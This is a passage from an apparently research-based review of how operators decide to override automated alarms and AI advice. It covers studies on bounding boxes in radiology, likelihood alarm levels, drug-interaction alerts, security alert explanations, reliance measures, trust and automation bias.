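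Another result suggests that the boxes had little to do with the effect on false alarms. In one of the sessions without boxes, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would not be saved in the patient's file. They then recommended needless scans for 80.5% of the false alarms, the same rate as with boxes. The radiologists may have found it easier to override the AI when nobody could later see that they had disagreed with it.

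In 2022, a larger group of 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was correct for six of the X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that supported the AI's diagnosis, while others saw a typical X-ray of a patient with the suggested disease.

When the advice was correct, physicians shown boxes made the right diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those shown a typical X-ray. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 24% and 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The boxes helped physicians accept correct advice, but too few cases had wrong advice to rule out a modest increase in errors. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more readily and after less thought, whether the advice was right or wrong. Since every physician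 saw an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether a box is better than no explanation.

The benefit of boxes also depended on expertise. When the advice was correct, boxes helped physicians who were not radiologists only when the AI stated high confidence, whereas they helped radiologists only when it stated low confidence. Perhaps radiologists could confirm an uncertain finding by looking in the box, while other physicians were less able to judge the image and had to depend on the AI's confidence.

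More recent studies also give mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, identified 13 studies of whether explanations improve the performance of clinicians who use AI. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. The studies covered other kinds of explanation as well as location marks. In some, explanations lowered trust when the advice was wrong, as a good check on an alarm should.

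*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) asked radiologists about several kinds of explanation for an AI that assessed how far a cancer had spread. One kind, which let them check individual lesions, made them more confident when it matched what they saw and less confident when it exposed an AI error. But it gave them little help in judging how the AI had used the lesions to reach its overall conclusion. A mark can therefore help an operator check whether there is a fault in a particular place, but not whether the system has drawn the right conclusion from several findings.

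Newer research also shows that wrong AI advice remains a problem in breast imaging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a simulation led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which wrong AI output influenced radiologists' decisions. He argues that safety depends on how people and the AI work together as well as on the algorithm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a pilot study by Chen and colleagues, who also measured how wrong suggestions affected reading times and where radiologists looked. These gaze data could help distinguish a radiologist who never examined the cancer from one who examined it and thought it was harmless.

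### The snake on the railway

An image is most useful for overriding an alarm when it shows what caused the alarm. In 2026, an AI system on a British train flagged a possible rail defect, but the image showed a snake crossing the track. Railway Pro's *AI mistook a snake for a rail defect* reports that Stuart Thomas, communications director of the train operator LNER, shared the picture online, and that the false alarm disrupted no services.

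The system, called Automated Intelligent Video Review, photographs the rails with cameras under the train. LNER's *Keeping customers moving* (2026) includes one of these photographs, in which a red circle marks a fault on the side of a rail. The system also gives correct alarms. In January 2026, a defect in Cambridgeshire caused more than 10,000 minutes of delays after a train driver reported it. A week later, the system found a minor fault near Retford that could have become more serious, and engineers repaired it overnight without delaying any trains.

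The image let anyone recognise the snake, whereas with only the message "rail defect", engineers might have had to visit the track to find out that nothing was wrong. A visible harmless cause, such as the snake, is much stronger evidence of a false alarm than an image in which nothing looks wrong. Suppose an animal or a piece of litter appears at the flagged spot in one in 1,000 correct alarms and one in 20 false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.02, so at a PPV of 0.5, seeing one lowers the probability of a defect to about 2%. The clean photograph on the factory line lowered it only to 31%.

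This reasoning depends on knowing which part of the image set off the alarm. A snake at the flagged spot explains the alarm, but a snake a metre away does not. An engineer who saw the image without a mark could easily blame the distant snake and dismiss a real crack. A snake at the flagged spot could also be covering a crack. LNER's trains cover most of its nearly 1,000-mile network every week, so engineers can usually check the same piece of rail again within days, after the snake has gone.

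## Stated likelihoods and written reasons

Many alarms are based on measurements that, unlike a photograph of a snake, mean little to the operator. Designers often add a probability or a written explanation to these alarms. Neither shows the operator the fault, and both usually come from the same system as the alarm, so the operator has to decide how far to believe them.

### One alarm split into levels

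An ordinary alarm system calculates a score for each case and sounds when the score passes a threshold. A likelihood alarm adds one or more higher thresholds. With two thresholds, a score between them might turn on a yellow light, and a score above both might turn on a red one. Real faults tend to score higher than harmless cases, so red alarms have a higher PPV than yellow ones.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant like the one described earlier. Of every 100 containers, 30 were faulty. The system flagged 68 of them, including about 29 of the faulty ones, and the students could not check any container. One group saw the same red light for all 68 alarms, while two other groups saw the alarms split into two or three levels.

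| Version | Light | Alarms | Correct alarms (approx.) | PPV | Alarms people acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One level** | Red | 68 | 29 | 0.43 | 38 |
| **Two levels** | Red | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 0.29 | 12 |
| **Three levels** | Red | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 0.50 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 0.18 | 1 |

Splitting the alarm sorts the same 29 correct alarms and 39 false ones into groups with different PPVs, without detecting any more faults. In the two-level version, a yellow light was correct 29% of the time, almost the same as the share of all containers that were faulty, so it added little information to the base rate. A green light was much more reassuring, since only about one in 32 containers with a green light was faulty.

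The earlier formula gives the PPV of each level if h is the share of all faults that fall in that level and f is the share of fault-free cases that do. The red level contained 14 of the 30 faulty containers and two of the 70 fault-free ones. If only 1% of containers were faulty, the same red level would have a PPV of 0.14. Its message in the experiment, that the molecular weight "is too high", would then be wrong about six times in seven. The words used to describe a level's likelihood therefore need to change when the base rate changes.

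Likelihood levels can still be useful when faults are rare. In *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, Clark and Bustamante (2008) had 40 students fly a simulated aircraft while deciding which engine alarms to acknowledge. Likelihood alarms made these decisions more accurate, and they helped more when the probability of an engine malfunction was 10% than when it was 90%.

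### Correct alarms at the lowest level

The students in the chemical plant followed every red alarm when the system had two or three levels but largely ignored the yellow ones. With two levels, they acted on 23% of yellow alarms, compared with 56% of alarms in the one-level version. They had no way to tell correct yellow alarms from false ones, so they probably left 11 or 12 of the 15 faulty containers that triggered yellow alarms unrepaired. With three levels, they acted on only one yellow alarm in 34, so the alarms made almost no difference for the six or so faults in that group.

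The faults that people caught at the red level roughly offset those they ignored at the lower level, and the total number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the versions. The levels made people more accurate by reducing the number of needless repairs.

The same three researchers later tested whether a single, stricter alarm would do as well. In an experiment with 60 students, they added a one-level alarm that sounded only for cases in the amber and red groups. It had a PPV of 0.69 and by design stayed silent for about seven of the 30 faults. People followed this alarm so consistently that they missed fewer faults than people using any of the other systems, even though those systems flagged nearly every fault. Ten of the 14 people using the three-level system ignored nearly all of its lowest-level alarms.

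This is a strong argument against low-level alarms that operators cannot check. But few manufacturers would want to explain why their system did not report a fault it had detected, and the researchers thought three levels were a reasonable compromise. In *The more the better*, Balaud and Manzey (2015) found that 48 participants made more correct decisions with three or four alarm levels than with two, but found no significant difference between three and four.

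### Levels combined with a raw-data check

A low-level alarm has a clearer purpose when operators can check it. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, gave 60 people either a one-level or a two-level alarm in the chemical plant. Half of each group could open a picture of the container, which showed 15 green marks if the container was sound and 16 if it was faulty.

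Without the picture, people followed about two-thirds of one-level alarms. People whose alarms had two levels followed 99% of high-level alarms and 31% of low-level ones, and made fewer errors overall. With the picture, people checked 92% of both one-level and low-level alarms, so they no longer ignored correct low-level alarms more often than one-level alarms. They checked only 37% of high-level alarms and followed the other 63% without checking.

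Once people could check, the levels no longer reduced their errors, because people could get the answer from the picture anyway. The levels did save some work: for every 100 containers, the system raised 68 alarms, and people made about 63 checks with one level and about 54 with two. People with two levels also completed more orders for chemicals, their other task. This gain was about as large without the picture, so fewer checks cannot be the only reason for it. Without the picture, people with two levels also responded to fewer alarms.

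The saving did not appear in every experiment. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports two further studies, which varied the proportion of alarms at each level and the effort needed for a check. The proportions made no difference to performance. When checking took more effort, likelihood alarms had no advantage over one-level alarms. This is surprising, because avoiding a check should be worth more when the check is harder. Perhaps people with one-level alarms also checked less when checks were harder, which would leave fewer checks for likelihood alarms to save.

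The picture in the 2014 experiment always gave the right answer if people counted the marks correctly. Levels should matter more when the evidence can miss a fault. Take the camera on the factory line, which shows 60% of cracks and produces a misleading mark in 10% of false alarms. After a clean photograph, the probability of a crack would be about 0.76 for a red alarm with the PPV in the table, but only 0.15 for a yellow one. If both errors are equally costly, the operator should override the yellow alarm and act on the red one, even though the photographs look the same. (This assumes that the camera shows the same share of cracks at each level, whereas cracks that produce a strong signal may also be easier to see.)

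The students who faced misleading indicators in the nuclear simulator benefited from likelihood alarms in this way, but the chemical plant experiments did not test whether people would trust a red alarm over a clean photograph.

### Laboratory values in drug alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact dangerously, and doctors override most of these alerts. One proposed remedy is to show facts about the patient alongside the alert. Duke, Li and Dexter (2013) tested this in a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors. The alerts were for drug combinations that can cause hyperkalaemia, a dangerously high level of potassium in the blood. One group of doctors saw ordinary alerts, and the other saw alerts that also gave the patient's latest potassium and creatinine results. High creatinine is a sign of poor kidney function, which makes hyperkalaemia more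 likely.

| Patients | Alerts followed without laboratory values | Alerts followed with laboratory values |
|---|---|---|
| **High risk** | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| **Normal risk** | 18.6% | 14.6% |

For high-risk patients, whose potassium or creatinine was already raised, showing the values made no significant difference to how often doctors followed the alerts. For patients with normal values, doctors followed significantly fewer alerts when the values were shown. This suggests that at least some doctors read the values, and that normal results influenced them more than abnormal ones did.

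Some of the additional overrides may have been good decisions, since a patient with normal potassium and healthy kidneys is at lower risk. But an interaction alert predicts the effect of taking two drugs together, which a potassium test done beforehand cannot show. A doctor who treats a normal result as proof that the alert is false makes the same mistake as the operator who clears a part because its surface looks intact.

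In *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients*, pharmacy professors Horn and Hansten concluded that the information alone was probably not enough to change behaviour. They suggested stronger alerts for potentially fatal interactions and more active involvement by pharmacists.

Another approach is to make the laboratory value part of a likelihood alarm, so that the software interprets it instead of the doctor. *Evaluation of Context-Specific Alerts for Potassium-Increasing Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a hospital that had classed all combinations of potassium-increasing drugs as absolutely forbidden. Its new system used information about the patient to choose between an alert that the combination was forbidden, advice to monitor potassium, and a third level that doctors did not see.

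*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review of alerts in pharmacies, includes a randomised trial in which alerts combining drug information with laboratory results reduced the share of inappropriate prescriptions from 49% to 33%. That trial compared alerts with usual care, whereas Duke and colleagues compared two versions of the same alert. It therefore shows that alerts based on laboratory data can improve prescribing, but not that displaying the data makes people follow them.

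### Confidence scores in security alerts

Companies employ security analysts to review alerts about possible attacks on their networks. An analyst often gathers evidence from several systems before either escalating an alert for further investigation or closing it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security centre where an AI assistant collected this evidence and drafted the report, and the analysts made the final decision.

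Human review removes false alarms but also some correct ones. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates this trade-off for hypothetical analysts who judge alerts with 90% accuracy. If they review very few alerts, 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events lead to action. If they review every alert, the figures fall to 88.5% and 0.7%. If one event in 100 is an attack, reviewing every alert rather than very few would prevent about 1,180 needless responses per 10,000 events but miss eight or nine more attacks. Full review would therefore be worthwhile unless missing an attack were more than about 137 times as bad as a needless response.

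Analysts often see a confidence score with the alert. The score helps them weigh the risk of a missed attack against that of a needless escalation only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of alerts scored at 30% are real attacks. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) used recorded network traffic and two detection models to compare three rules for responding to scores. They assumed that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a needless escalation, which gives a threshold of 0.09, the same as on the factory line.

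| Rule for escalating | Missed attacks, model 1 | Needless escalations, model 1 | Missed attacks, model 2 | Needless escalations, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score of at least 0.5** | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| **Uncalibrated score of at least 0.7** | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| **Calibrated score of at least 0.09** | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

No people took part in this test. The 0.7 rule represents analysts who close any alert that does not look nearly certain, and the 0.09 rule represents analysts who always follow the system's recommendation. The results show how much a threshold that ignores the consequences of errors can matter, but not whether analysts would accept a recommendation to escalate an alert with a stated probability of only 10%. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study with 40 people but have not run it.

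The rules also differ in both threshold and calibration, so the test does not show how much calibration contributed. The third rule included a safeguard that escalated alerts with scores between 0.45 and 0.55 as uncertain, but it had no effect because the rule already escalated every alert with a score above 0.09.

### Four ways to explain a security alert

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. The first style was a bar showing the AI's confidence, and the second was a written reason of two or three sentences. The third was a counterfactual, a description of what would have to be different for the AI to change its recommendation (for example, that the alert would have lower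 priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats). The fourth showed the confidence bar first and let people open a written reason.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | First decision changed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence bar** | 65% | 12% | 18.4 seconds |
| **Written reason** | 71% | 18% | 16.7 seconds |
| **Counterfactual** | 78% | 19% | 21.2 seconds |
| **Confidence bar with optional reason** | 82% | 23% | 19.1 seconds |

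People were significantly more accurate with either of the last two styles than with a confidence bar or a written reason alone. The written reason was the quickest to use, but Rajhans found that novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Counterfactuals took the most mental effort, but they may have helped because they gave the analyst a specific fact to question, such as whether the address belonged on the list.

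The study is small, with 96 decisions for each style. Every style included some explanation, so the study cannot show whether any of them was better than no explanation. It also combines correct and false alarms in one accuracy figure. Rajhans describes the 23% of decisions that changed as justified, but the measure counted every change, including any from a right answer to a wrong one.

### Warranted and unwarranted changes of mind

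Researchers often measure reliance on a system by how often people agree with it, or how often they switch to its answer after first disagreeing. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls these the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. Neither measure distinguishes correcting a mistake from abandoning a right answer.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out their definitions. The person makes a decision, sees the system's answer and then decides again:

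- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong.

Suppose an inspector and a detector disagree about 40 parts. The detector is right on 30 of them and the inspector on the other ten. After seeing the detector's explanations, the inspector switches to its answer on 15 of the 30 and on seven of the ten. RAIR is 0.5, RSR is 0.3, and the inspector makes a net gain of eight correct decisions. A second inspector switches on 13 of the 30 and nine of the ten. Both inspectors switch on 22 of the 40 parts, a switch fraction of 0.55, but the second has an RSR of 0.1 and a net gain of four correct decisions.

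Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the older approach of checking only whether the final decision accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. This approach credits the system even when the person would have been right without it. Another ten also considered the person's first decision, made before seeing the advice, as RAIR and RSR do. The remaining two used another classification. All but two of the studies tested novices.

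An operator usually sees the alarm before forming any opinion, so there may be no earlier decision to compare with the final one. Researchers studying overrides could ask operators to decide once after seeing only the alarm and again after seeing the evidence displayed with it. Switching from acting on the alarm to overriding it would then be warranted only if the alarm was false.

### Conversation or dashboard

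*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to study alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants knew something about AI or machine learning but did not have to be drone operators. Each reviewed 20 verdicts from a detection system, 14 right and six wrong. The researchers chose verdicts whose stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

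One group saw only the verdict. The second could also use a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced the verdict and how different measurements would change it. The third could ask a chatbot, which drew on the same information and answered in ordinary sentences.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreement fraction** | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| **Switch fraction** | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
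| **RAIR** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **RSR** | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| **Correct decisions** | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Dashboard users and chatbot users switched equally often, but chatbot users kept far fewer of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Chatbot users also rated the explanations slightly higher. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers made it easier to accept the system's verdicts without inspecting the data.

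Both kinds of explanation made people more accurate than the verdict alone. But accepting every verdict would have been right 70% of the time, and people with the chatbot did hardly better than that, while people with the dashboard did only a little better. If people simply accepted or rejected each verdict, the averages imply that those with either kind of explanation accepted about 13 of the 14 right verdicts, compared with 10.6 for those with none. They accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts with the dashboard and 4.8 with the chatbot. The explanations therefore prevented some mistaken overrides but did not help people catch the system's errors.

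The difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the table suggests, because the significance tests compared all three groups at once and each person's RSR depended on at most six wrong verdicts. Still, according to *Explain To Decide* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues had already found the same general pattern, in which explanations affected RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR.

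### Whether a reason can replace visible evidence

On the factory line, a written reason such as "echo from 4 mm below the surface" describes a fault that the photograph cannot show. If the reason is true and the PPV is 0.5, a clean photograph leaves the probability of a crack at 0.5 instead of lowering it to 0.31. When a miss is twice as bad as a needless inspection, this changes the right decision from overriding to inspecting.

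The reason raises the probability above 0.5 only if it is more common with correct alarms than with false ones. Like the levels of a likelihood alarm, each kind of reason has its own PPV. Engineers might find that 80% of alarms with an echo from that depth are correct, which would make the reason good evidence. But if the system produces an equally plausible reason for every alarm, the reason has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 0.5.

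People seem to treat fluent reasons less sceptically. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a language model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it linked to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources had a smaller effect than explanations on reliance on right answers, but they made people rely less on wrong ones.

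These explanations gave details supporting an answer but did not necessarily reflect how the model had produced it. A language model that explains an alarm can also write a convincing account of a crack without using the measurements that set off the detector. A source lets the reader check something outside the explanation. For an alarm, this would be a link from the explanation to the ultrasonic trace, with the echo marked.

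Professionals may want to check an automated system's output even when it comes with an explanation. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that crime analysts often cross-checked an AI system's suggestions using their traditional methods of comparing offenders' behaviour. A written reason can replace a photograph that could not show the fault, but the operator still needs a way to check whether the reason is true. On the factory line, the operator could run a second ultrasonic scan at the stated depth.

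### When the text and the data disagree

A written reason can also contradict the data beside it. The text might describe an echo from a depth of 4 mm when the trace shows one from 9 mm, or a high potassium level when the laboratory value is normal. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Participants in their preliminary study of 16 people also took inconsistencies as a sign that the model was unreliable.

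The effect of a contradiction on trust in a correct alarm is less clear. The inconsistencies that Kim and colleagues examined occurred in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, so noticing them helped people. The result does not show whether people would also reject a right answer with a flawed explanation. The inconsistencies also arose naturally, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

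In many systems, one program raises the alarm and another writes the explanation. In the drone study, a conventional classifier gave the verdict and a language model only described the results. If the language model had misreported a measurement, the verdict would have been just as likely to be right. A contradiction between the explanation and the measurements is evidence against an alarm only if such contradictions are more common when the alarm is false.

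Suppose the text contradicts the data in 10% of correct alarms and 30% of false ones. A contradiction lowers the probability of a fault from 0.5 to 0.25 for an ordinary alarm, and from 0.88 to 0.71 for a red one. If missing a fault is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, the operator should still inspect the part in both cases. The most useful next step is to compare the trace with the rule that set off the alarm. If the echo at 9 mm is strong enough to trigger the detector, the text is wrong about the depth, but the part may still be cracked.

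## How evidence changes trust and checking over time

An operator who clears a flagged part because its photograph looks clean may never learn whether the decision was right, because a crack below the surface might not cause a failure until years after the part leaves the factory. To the operator, the alarm looks like another false one. If this happens often, the operator may come to think the detector is less accurate than it is and override its correct alarms more readily.

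### How correct alarms could come to seem false

Suppose the operator counts an alarm as correct only when the photograph seems to show a crack. The PPV that the operator perceives is then

perceived PPV = PPV × s + (1 − PPV) × g

where s is the evidence sensitivity and g is the share of false alarms with a misleading mark. With the earlier figures for the factory line (a PPV of 0.5, s = 0.6 and g = 0.1), the perceived PPV is 0.35.

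An operator who knew both rates could calculate the true figure as (0.35 − 0.1) ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5. The overconfident operator, who believes the camera shows 95% of cracks, would get (0.35 − 0.1) ÷ (0.95 − 0.1), or about 0.29, and would therefore underestimate how reliable the detector is.

An operator who underestimates the PPV can make the wrong decision even if they allow for the camera's limits when judging each part. If they start from a PPV of 0.35, they will put the probability of a crack at 0.19 after seeing a clean photograph, when it is actually 0.31. If a miss is three times as bad as a needless inspection, a part should be inspected when the probability of a crack is above 0.25, so the operator will override alarms that deserve an inspection.

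A low perceived PPV also leads the operator to demand stronger evidence. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless inspection, the best cutoff for the likelihood ratio rises from 0.1 to about 0.19 when the perceived PPV falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Some faint lines then no longer justify an inspection. If the operator counts those alarms as false too, the perceived PPV falls again. It won't reach zero, because the operator will still confirm some alarms by seeing obvious cracks.

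When operators override an alarm, they also lose information that could correct their estimate of its reliability. If they clear a clean-looking part without inspecting it, they don't learn whether it has a hidden crack.

Researchers have measured some parts of this loop, but others are inferences.

| Step in the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| **The operator remembers a correct alarm with a clean photograph as false** | Inferred; one study of how people rate an AI points the other way |
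| **The perceived PPV falls below the true PPV** | People do underestimate good alarms, but a link to hidden faults is inferred |
| **The operator responds to fewer alarms** | Measured in laboratory experiments |
| **The operator overrides later correct alarms** | Measured in laboratories, but not found in a study of air traffic control |

### Mistakes on cases that look easy

When a detector flags a hidden crack, it seems incompetent as well as wrong, because the part looks plainly intact. People seem to penalise such apparently obvious errors heavily. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, describes work by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006), who found that people distrusted a detector and underestimated its reliability when it failed on images that looked easy. Misses and false alarms on these images had similar effects on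 trust. People may lose trust after such failures because they use their own eyesight to judge what a machine can detect.

Müller ran three experiments, each with 33 people, on an AI meant to detect anyone near a railway track. Participants saw sequences of ten images in which red highlights marked the people the AI had supposedly found, then rated its performance from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the AI had highlighted everyone, 66 when it had missed someone who was relatively hard to see, and 54 when it had missed someone in plain view.

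How visible the missed person was may not explain all of the difference between 66 and 54. People in plain view tended to be closer to the train, and the AI had often detected them in earlier images and then stopped detecting them. Danger had a particularly large effect. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the track close to the train, the average rating was 36, compared with 82 for someone far away and off the track. Müller had told participants that the AI could not judge danger.

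Occasional errors also weighed heavily in overall judgements. When the AI missed someone in plain view, participants rated the whole sequence 54, although their ratings of its ten images averaged 69. If operators remember alarms in the same way, a few apparent failures could disproportionately lower their opinion of a detector.

Müller's participants praised the AI for highlighting distant people whom they could not yet see. This counts against the idea that people treat a detection as false when they cannot see its object. The AI never gave a false alarm in the first experiment. In the second, it wrongly highlighted objects such as safety vests and posters in a third of the sequences, but ratings for the fully correct sequences stayed at 95. The lack of false alarms in the first experiment therefore may not explain the praise.

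However, participants had good reasons to rate the AI generously. They had already watched the whole sequence, and people who were tiny in the early images often became larger in the later ones, which could confirm that the AI had been right. An operator on the factory line has no later photograph that shows the hidden crack. Participants also didn't have to do anything if they believed the AI, whereas an operator who believes a detector has to inspect the part. Müller measured ratings of the AI rather than decisions to override it, so it is unclear from these experiments whether operators would be as generous to an alarm when they can see no defect.

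### Whether trust causes compliance

According to many theories, an alarm's reliability affects behaviour through trust, so an operator who sees false alarms loses trust and then stops responding. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, tested this with 56 people in the version of the simulated chemical plant where nobody could check the containers. The design and group sizes match the first chemical plant experiment described earlier, so both publications probably report the same people.

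After the practice containers, participants estimated how many alarms had been correct (their perceived PPV) and marked on a scale how much they trusted the alarms. Perceived PPV predicted their later response rate much better than trust did, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.35 respectively. The correlation between perceived PPV and trust was only 0.30.

Wiczorek and Manzey then used a mediation analysis to test whether perceived PPV affected responses through trust, and found no sign that it did. Their three correlations imply that trust accounted for only about 8% of the association between perceived PPV and responses, which is too little to distinguish from zero with 56 people.

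Trust ratings were lowest when the PPV was 0.5, and higher both for alarms that were mostly correct and for alarms that were mostly false. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarm was. Someone who knows that nine alarms in ten are false can predict fairly well that the next one will be false, and so will ignore it.

Trust may still matter. Other studies have found that it is closely related to responses, and a single scale measures it only crudely. Participants also had no raw data from which to learn how the alarm worked, which Wiczorek and Manzey consider an important source of trust. People who can examine a photograph or a trace might develop a kind of trust that affects their decisions more. Still, a survey showing that operators trust a detector is weak evidence that they will follow it. Müller cites a similar mismatch in 2025 work by Huegli and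 colleagues, where a detector's mistakes lowered people's performance but not their trust.

The experiment also shows that people can underestimate an alarm even when no faults are hidden from them. Participants guessed too low when the PPV was 0.7 or 0.9, and too high when it was 0.1, even though a buzzer had sounded after every wrong response in practice. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka found a similar error among students using an automated aid in a simulated cockpit. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated 82% on average. Accurate gauges and a map were always on the screen, so invisible faults cannot explain the difference. If a factory operator thinks a good detector is mediocre, the photographs may be only part of the reason.

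### Air traffic controllers

In laboratory experiments, people usually respond less to alarms as false ones become more common. The student pilots tested by Wickens and Colcombe, for example, complied less with traffic alerts when more of them were false. A study of working air traffic controllers did not find this effect.

*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar recordings to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft may soon be closer together than the rules allow. Of the alerts, 47% were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss true ones or respond to them late more often, and aircraft there did not come too close together more often.

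The recordings also suggest why, since controllers often acted before the alert appeared and so must have noticed the problem themselves. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) reports on 607 conflict alerts from 22 facilities. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en route conflict alerts, and none of these cases led to an operational error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. The two studies may share some data, since both include five en route facilities and Wickens commented on the earlier analysis.

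Few responses could therefore have depended on the alert. If the 67% applies equally to all facilities, controllers acted after the alert in about 13% of en route cases and 18% of cases nearer airports. They would probably have acted in some of those cases without the alert.

A controller's main job is to watch the same traffic that the alert system monitors. The radar display shows where the aircraft are, so a real conflict is usually visible to someone looking for it, and evidence sensitivity is probably high. A correct alert agrees with what the controller has already seen, so the controller has no reason to remember it as false. The student pilots, by contrast, also had to steer, and they relied more on the alert to know when to look at the traffic.

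The study is therefore a counterexample to the claim that false alarms always make people ignore correct ones, but it gives little basis for conclusions about alarms whose evidence cannot show the fault. For example, a photograph does not show a crack below the surface, even if the operator looks at it before the detector sounds.

The finding has other limits. Five facilities is a small sample for detecting a relationship between false-alert rates and behaviour. Alerts also matter most when a controller has overlooked a conflict, which is rare. Allendoerfer and colleagues still worried that unhelpful alerts could make controllers less responsive. They estimated that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. These included alerts that were correct under the system's rule but came after the controller had dealt with the problem.

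The false alert rate can also be far higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and expert reviewers judged 313 of them to be false. Errors in combining aircraft positions from different sensors were one cause. With a PPV below 1%, controllers almost never see a correct alert, so the finding of no cry-wolf effect at 47% may not apply to them.

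### When operators follow the system instead

Good experiences with an automated system can instead lead operators to trust it too much. Each time its advice proves correct, checking seems less worthwhile. Checking less usually causes no harm, which encourages operators to check even less. When the system does make a mistake, the operator may accept it even though checking the evidence would have exposed it.

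Skitka measured both kinds of automation bias in the simulated cockpit. The 80 students had to follow a moving target with a joystick while responding to gauges and to points on a map. Half had an automated aid that signaled when to respond, and Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to flag six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

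On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. These errors were more common among students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the task. The aid was still useful overall, because students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

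These students had ideal evidence for overriding the aid, because the instruments were always right and always in view. They also underestimated the aid's reliability. People who have a low opinion of a system may therefore still fail to check it, especially while another task needs their attention.

This fits the account by Parasuraman and Manzey, who trace such errors to competing demands on attention. In their review, they found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that practice alone does not remove it. Automation bias can also affect teams. In Skitka's second experiment, students working in pairs followed as many wrong instructions as students working alone.

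### Looking without taking in the evidence

Operators may check the right data and still not notice what it shows. In *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Students could test it by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which showed its readings for ten seconds. They had trained for about four hours to diagnose faults without the aid, and the researchers warned them to always check its diagnoses.

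At the end of the experiment the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students accepted it. Six had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it was much lower than normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and accepted it anyway.

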